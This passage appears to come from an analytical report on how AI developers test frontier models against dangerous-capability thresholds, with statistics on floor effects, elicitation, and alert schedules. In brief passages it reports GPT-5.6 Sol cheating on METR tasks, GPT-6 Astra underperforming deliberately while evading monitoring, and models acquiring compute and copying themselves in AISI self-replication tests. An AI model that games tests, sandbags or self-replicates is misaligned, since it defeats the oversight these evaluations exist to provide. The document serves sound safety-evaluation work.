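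Comparing a new model with an earlier one that was judged to be below the threshold saves a lot of testing. The comparison is sound if the earlier decision was right and the new model is no better, but any mistake in that decision carries over to the new model. A series of models can also cross a threshold through modest improvements, with no single model standing out.

Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no thresholds in general. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This avoids claiming more certainty than the tests can give, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would have changed the decision.

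Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert levels below them. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google gave cyber defenders access to the model first and emphasised its work with the US government on testing before release. A developer can hold back general access as a precaution without showing that the model is below a threshold.

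### A decision in numbers: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, shows what a low score looks like when the task has no simple pass or fail. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. People worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored the teams' reports. Neither subject is a weapon, so the scenarios appear to be harmless stand-ins.

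| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report to date | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days |
| The same estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days |
| Bacteriophage participants who said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said so | 14 of 16 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details are important. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

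The feasibility score is the strongest part of this case. A weapon has to work, so a model whose help never leads to a feasible plan lacks something necessary. The other figures show that a system can score low on the deciding measure while its users depend on it heavily for the rest of the work. The estimated time saved has also risen by nearly 80% since Opus 5.5, a model from September.

The low scores need cautious interpretation, partly because there are so few reports. Even if all 32 participants had worked alone and written one report each, with none scoring above 3, the results would be compatible with up to 9% of such reports scoring higher. They worked in teams, so there were fewer reports and the upper limit is higher than 9%. CB-2 also concerns well-resourced groups, which would have far more than 16 hours. The teams also reported significant problems with the software and tools,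 which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's ability, so the harness may explain some of the low scores.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but fairly asks how high a score would have triggered the threshold. If a company doesn't name that score in advance, it can explain away each small rise, and nobody can check whether the test could have led to a different conclusion. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement before release.

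The reliance on human teams is not new. MCNAIR pointed it out when reviewing Anthropic's CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1, and the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. An automated test can supply thousands of attempts, while an exercise with expert teams supplies a few dozen at most. Human exercises may still be better evidence for CB-2, because the threshold is about what a team can do with the model's help.

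Mowshowitz rejects a different decision in the same card, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's September card had used a sustained doubling of the pace of development as its measure. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close. Ruling out a doubling requires the upper end of the range, not just the best guess, to be below 2, and here the upper end is 3.

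### Tests that frontier systems no longer fail

In cybersecurity, the strongest models no longer score near zero on some very hard tests. AISI's human experts spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 full attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol agrees with OpenAI's finding in July.

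Scores on the test went from floor to ceiling in one generation of models. The test can't rank the two Astra models, just as it couldn't rank two models that always failed. By the same reasoning as for zero successes, 12 successes in 12 attempts give a 95% lower bound of 78% on the pass rate.

These successes do not prove that the models could break into any protected organisation. The network had no real users and no team responding to the attack, and a technical error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. Passing a task that is easier than the real activity does not show whether a system has reached the safety threshold.

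OpenAI had better evidence for deciding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test based on recently disclosed ones. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of the protected environment of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. A few successes like these on real software can establish that a model has an ability, while hundreds of failures only put an upper limit on the estimate of how often it succeeds.

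Once a model scores above the floor of a test, the test can no longer support the claim that the model is below a safety threshold. The developer then needs a different argument or a harder test, which takes time to build. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

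### How far a faulty test can lower the score

A claim that a model is below a safety threshold has to hold for the people who will use the model, and they may get better performance from it than the testers did. Any system can look safe if testers do a poor job of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance.

Some errors are plain mistakes in the harness. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days later because the original runs had been misconfigured. HealthBench isn't used to decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold, but the correction shows that such errors can get past a well-funded company's checks. Harness errors can also help models, as the one in Zero Energy did, but the dangerous errors for a rule-out are those that turn successes into failures.

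The scoring rule can have a much larger effect. As Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
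| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring useful work. It is the less cautious choice for showing that a model is below a threshold, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, so that conclusion must rest mainly on other evidence about the model.

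Refusals reduce the number of real attempts. If a model refuses 270 of 300 requests and fails the other 30, only those 30 attempts are evidence about its ability. The upper bound on its pass rate is then 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 failed attempts would give. The higher bound applies to a user who finds a way around the refusals. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version of the model that seldom refuses. Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training when it tested Opus 5.5 on online influence campaigns, and AISI ran Zero Energy without the safeguards that the public versions have.

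Elicitation can be weak even when nothing is broken. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% as a single model and 91.9% in a mode that passes parts of the work to other copies of the model, according to Buntz. That gain is about 0.36 units on the Rasch scale, enough to raise a system from 50% to 59% on items at its own level. It is only 3 percentage points here because the score was already high. More computing can also help, as it did in AISI's network tests.

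A tester can allow for such gains by adding a margin. If better tools could add one unit of ability, the upper end of the estimate should be below −1 instead of 0. But nobody knows how large the margin should be until someone finds the better tools.

A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Can any test set an upper limit on ability?

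Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a low score can't show that a system is below a safety threshold. In their view, evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they can't establish upper bounds, reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They call these limits fundamental to current methods and conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

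One success shows that a system can do a task, which sets a lower bound on its capability. An upper bound is harder to establish because a failure shows only that the system didn't do the task with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget, and no tester can try every combination.

Other researchers have tried to build an acceptable argument from failures anyway. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument", the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. It is one way to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyber attacks. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

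1. Risk models describe the ways in which the system could cause serious harm.
2. Proxy tasks stand in for the abilities that each risk model requires.
3. Evaluation settings fix how testers run those tasks, including the tools and help the system gets.
4. The results show that the system falls short on the tasks.

The template makes the argument's assumptions explicit, so a critic can challenge each one. The list of risk models may be incomplete. A proxy task may be harder than the real activity, or unnecessary for an attacker, so failing it may show little. The settings may give the system fewer tools than an attacker would. The scores are evidence only for the fourth step, so running more attempts can't fix problems in the other three. If each of the four steps independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 81% chance of holding.

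Of the two 2024 safety-case papers, the general one explicitly doesn't claim that its sketch of an inability case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept.

The disagreement is partly about what an upper bound has to cover. Barnett and Thiergart are right if it must cover every possible way of using the system. But a safety case only has to cover the plausible users, tools and budgets in a stated setting. This is easy for a system far below the threshold. GPT-2 failed most of METR's one-step tasks, and no plausible harness would have let it carry out a long attack on a network. For a system near the threshold, the likely gains from better elicitation may be as large as the remaining gap, so the objection applies in practice as well as in theory.

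Later work adds that a safety case can go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. An inability argument also needs to be kept up to date. Users may gain better tools after a model's release even if its weights stay the same, so failures recorded on release day may describe a weaker system than the one in use a year later.

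On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The note is about its alignment tests, in which a failure means that the model behaved badly. The same statistics apply when a model has no observed successes in a test of dangerous abilities.

Part of the dispute no longer matters in practice for the most capable models. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-6 Astra or its successors are unable to do serious harm in cybersecurity, because its own tests showed otherwise. Its case for releasing them depends on safeguards such as monitoring, refusals and restricted access. Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability still matter where companies report that it is below the threshold, as Anthropic does for new biological weapons and OpenAI does for the Critical level in biology.

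## How much warning is there once scores leave the floor?

Once models begin to pass a test of a dangerous ability, the time left to prepare safeguards or a harder test depends on how quickly scores climb from a few per cent to a high level. On recent tests, the climb has taken from under six months to over two years.

### Four climbs from the floor

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led at release in March with 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's page on that model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that also preserves the model's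 hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (OpenAI rounds this to 98%). Between those two scores, in June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have been only about 9% on the rest.

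The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. Across 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

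### How long the general trend would take

METR's model gives a rough forecast for a single task. In that model, the odds of success are proportional to the time horizon raised to the power of 0.86. That exponent follows from 80% time horizons being a fifth as long as 50% time horizons.

A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a rate of 50% means even odds. To get from one to the other, the horizon must grow by a factor of

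19^(1/0.86) ≈ 30, which is log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings.

At one doubling every four months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, this takes about 20 months.

| Change in success rate | Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 7 times | 2.8 | 11 months |
| 5% to 50% | 30 times | 4.9 | 20 months |
| 50% to 80% | 5 times | 2.3 | 9 months |

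In the first row, a tester who can detect a pass rate of 1% gets 11 months more warning than one who can detect only rates of 5% or higher, but needs about five times as many attempts.

The speed of progress affects the amount of warning more than the slope does. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that range of slopes puts the climb from 5% to 50% at between 17 and 22 months. The climb would take 34 months at their long-run doubling time of 207 days, and 11 months at the doubling time of about 70 days that they got by applying their method to SWE-bench Verified.

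The next table treats each test's average score as the success rate on a single task and compares the actual climb with the same four-month trend:

| Test | Change in score | Time it took | Time at the trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hour-long software tasks | under 5% to over 40% | about 18 months | 17 months |
| AISI, self-replication skills | under 5% to over 60% | about 28 months | 22 months |
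| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months | 45 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% to 62.7% | under 6 months | 39 months |

AISI's two series are close to the trend, although their starting and end points are only bounds. Scores on FrontierMath rose about three times as fast as the trend, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 about seven times as fast. Scores on a real test should, if anything, rise more slowly than the formula predicts, because the tasks differ in difficulty and systems solve the easiest ones first.

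### Questions that today's models fail

One reason for the difference is how people build new benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Kwa and colleagues note that its makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the time. Filtering like this creates a floor effect on purpose.

Suppose a test's makers start with 1,000 questions. A model gets half of them right 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, so its average score is 47.5%. The makers have it answer each question once and drop the ones it gets right. About 50 of the easier questions and 475 of the harder ones remain, and the model's score on them is zero because only questions it got wrong were kept. If the same model takes the filtered test again, it gets about 69 of the 525 right, or 13%, without having improved. If the makers screen with five such models, almost all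 of the easier questions disappear and each model scores about 5% on a second run.

The Humanity's Last Exam paper warns that small changes in accuracy close to zero are not strong evidence of progress. The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, where models played 55 games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, worth one fifteenth of the score for a five-level game. Completing one more of these tutorials as efficiently as a person adds 0.12 percentage points to the overall score, more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (0.50%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.40%).

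Filtering also leaves questions in a narrow band of difficulty just above what the best models can do. Once models improve enough to solve some of them, the rest are not much harder, so the score rises steeply.

ARC-AGI-3 also limits how hard its games can be for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it, and designed the games to take no more than about 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so at the typical slope it would be expected to complete 96% of 20-minute tasks, but it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3.

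The benchmark therefore consisted of exceptions to METR's trend, tasks on which models did far worse than the time people take would suggest. The cause was something more specific than a short horizon, so the model's horizon didn't have to grow 30-fold before it could do them. Once developers had dealt with that problem, scores could quickly catch up with the trend. ARC Prize observed a "binary-like" pattern in the strongest models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

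### Ability that the score was hiding

The harness was only part of the obstacle. In one variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the official setup and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built with knowledge of some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with both.

In July, OpenAI found that enabling two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with both features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including its own, for comparing this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

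The scoring rule also hid progress. A model's score on each level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%, at which point the test stops the run. A model could finish every level of every game and score only 4% overall, then reach 100% by becoming five times as efficient. The squared score is a reasonable measure of how efficiently a model learns, but a count of completed levels would give earlier warning.

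Scores don't always rise quickly after they leave the floor. ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, required systems to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of its 2020 competition scored about 20% on the private test with a brute-force search. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance stayed below 20% until 2024, five years after the test's release. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the later gains by language models to systems that reason at length before answering. A forecast based on the first successes would have missed both the long plateau and the sudden gains that followed.

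### Alerts below the threshold

A developer that can't predict how scores will rise can prepare by acting before its models reach the capability threshold. Google DeepMind does this with alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company studies how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response, which usually includes safeguards.

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, tied the alert to the interval between tests. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms into one measure, and a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Google wanted to be confident that a model would set off the alert at least one such interval before reaching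 the critical level.

That plan requires tests on which a model scores above the floor well before it becomes dangerous. Suppose the critical level is an ability of 0 on the Rasch scale. In METR's model, each doubling of the time horizon adds about 0.6 units, so at one doubling every four months, ability rises by 0.15 units a month. A developer that tests every six months and needs four months to put safeguards in place must allow for ten months of progress, or 1.5 units. If it allows one more unit for users who get better performance from the model than the testers did, it should set the alert at −2.5.

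The developer could look for this level with 20 items as hard as the critical level, or with 20 easier ones:

| | Items at difficulty 0 | Items at difficulty −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of a system at −2.5 | 7.6% | 50% |
| Pass rate of a system at −4, ten months earlier | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| Rule for raising the alert | at least 1 success | at least 7 successes |
| Chance of an alert at −2.5 | 79% | 94% |
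| Chance of an alert at −4 | 30% | 6% |

With the hard items, the developer misses one in five of the systems that should set off the alert, and nearly a third of much weaker systems set it off. The easier items reduce both error rates to about 6%.

The easier items must be steps towards the dangerous activity, and some steps come much earlier than others. In AISI's self-replication tests, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and stay there. AISI also points out that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in real conditions. An average above 60% is a good reason to raise an alert, but it is weak evidence that a model could complete the whole process.

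### How often to test

If D is the distance between the alert and the critical level after the allowance for better elicitation, g is the monthly growth in ability and L is the time needed for safeguards, the longest safe interval between tests is

D/g − L.

In the example, the safe interval is 1.5/0.15 − 4, or six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the interval shrinks to one month, because the time needed for safeguards stays the same. On ARC-AGI-3, the log-odds of the score rose by about one unit a month. At that speed, a model would cross the whole distance in six weeks. No testing schedule would leave four months for safeguards, and the alert would have to be set at a much lower score.

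Ability also rises in steps, because developers release separate models. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, the log-odds rose by 3.0 units from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, twice the distance in the example. After a jump that large, the first model to set off the alert could already be above the critical level. Testing unfinished versions during training reduces this risk. It is also better to measure the interval in effective compute than in calendar time alone.

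Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, no longer gives the sixfold figure. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and tests later versions if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier decision. It may test more often or move the alert if progress makes the safety buffer too small. This suits uneven progress better than a fixed interval, but outsiders no longer have a number to check the buffer against.

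A weak harness can use up the buffer without anyone noticing. AISI found that on SWE-bench, even the newest models with a basic harness had historically scored below the previous generation's models with the best available harness. A developer that tests with a basic harness may therefore see a given level of performance a full model generation after skilled users do.

### An alert that has already sounded

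Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example of the system in cybersecurity. Google tested its models on 50 challenges that each require one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then gave Gemini 3 Pro 13 new challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

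Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. This is a good rule for an alert because it picks up rare successes. A model with a 2% pass rate has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The zero on the new challenges is less conclusive. If the 13 are a random sample, the model could still solve up to 21% of such attacks, at the 95% bound. For each challenge it failed, the same bound on its pass rate is 26% after 10 attempts and 1.5% after 200. The report doesn't break down attempts by challenge.

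The alert also no longer provides new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off a cyber alert, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so too without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a tracker's summary of Google's document. A model that solves 11 of 12 challenges has almost no room to raise its score, while a model that solves 0 of 13 could improve a good deal before its score changed. Google's two tests leave the same kind of gap that METR had between its one-step tasks and its longer ones. Challenges with two or three stages, or credit for each completed stage, would show how fast a model is improving within that gap.

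Google can also move an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had revised its framework in between to reflect real-world harm more closely. Version 3.1 of the framework allows Google to update a threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the old threshold was too cautious, but the judgement that a model is still far away often relies on harder tests where it scores zero, and those tests give the least information about the remaining distance.
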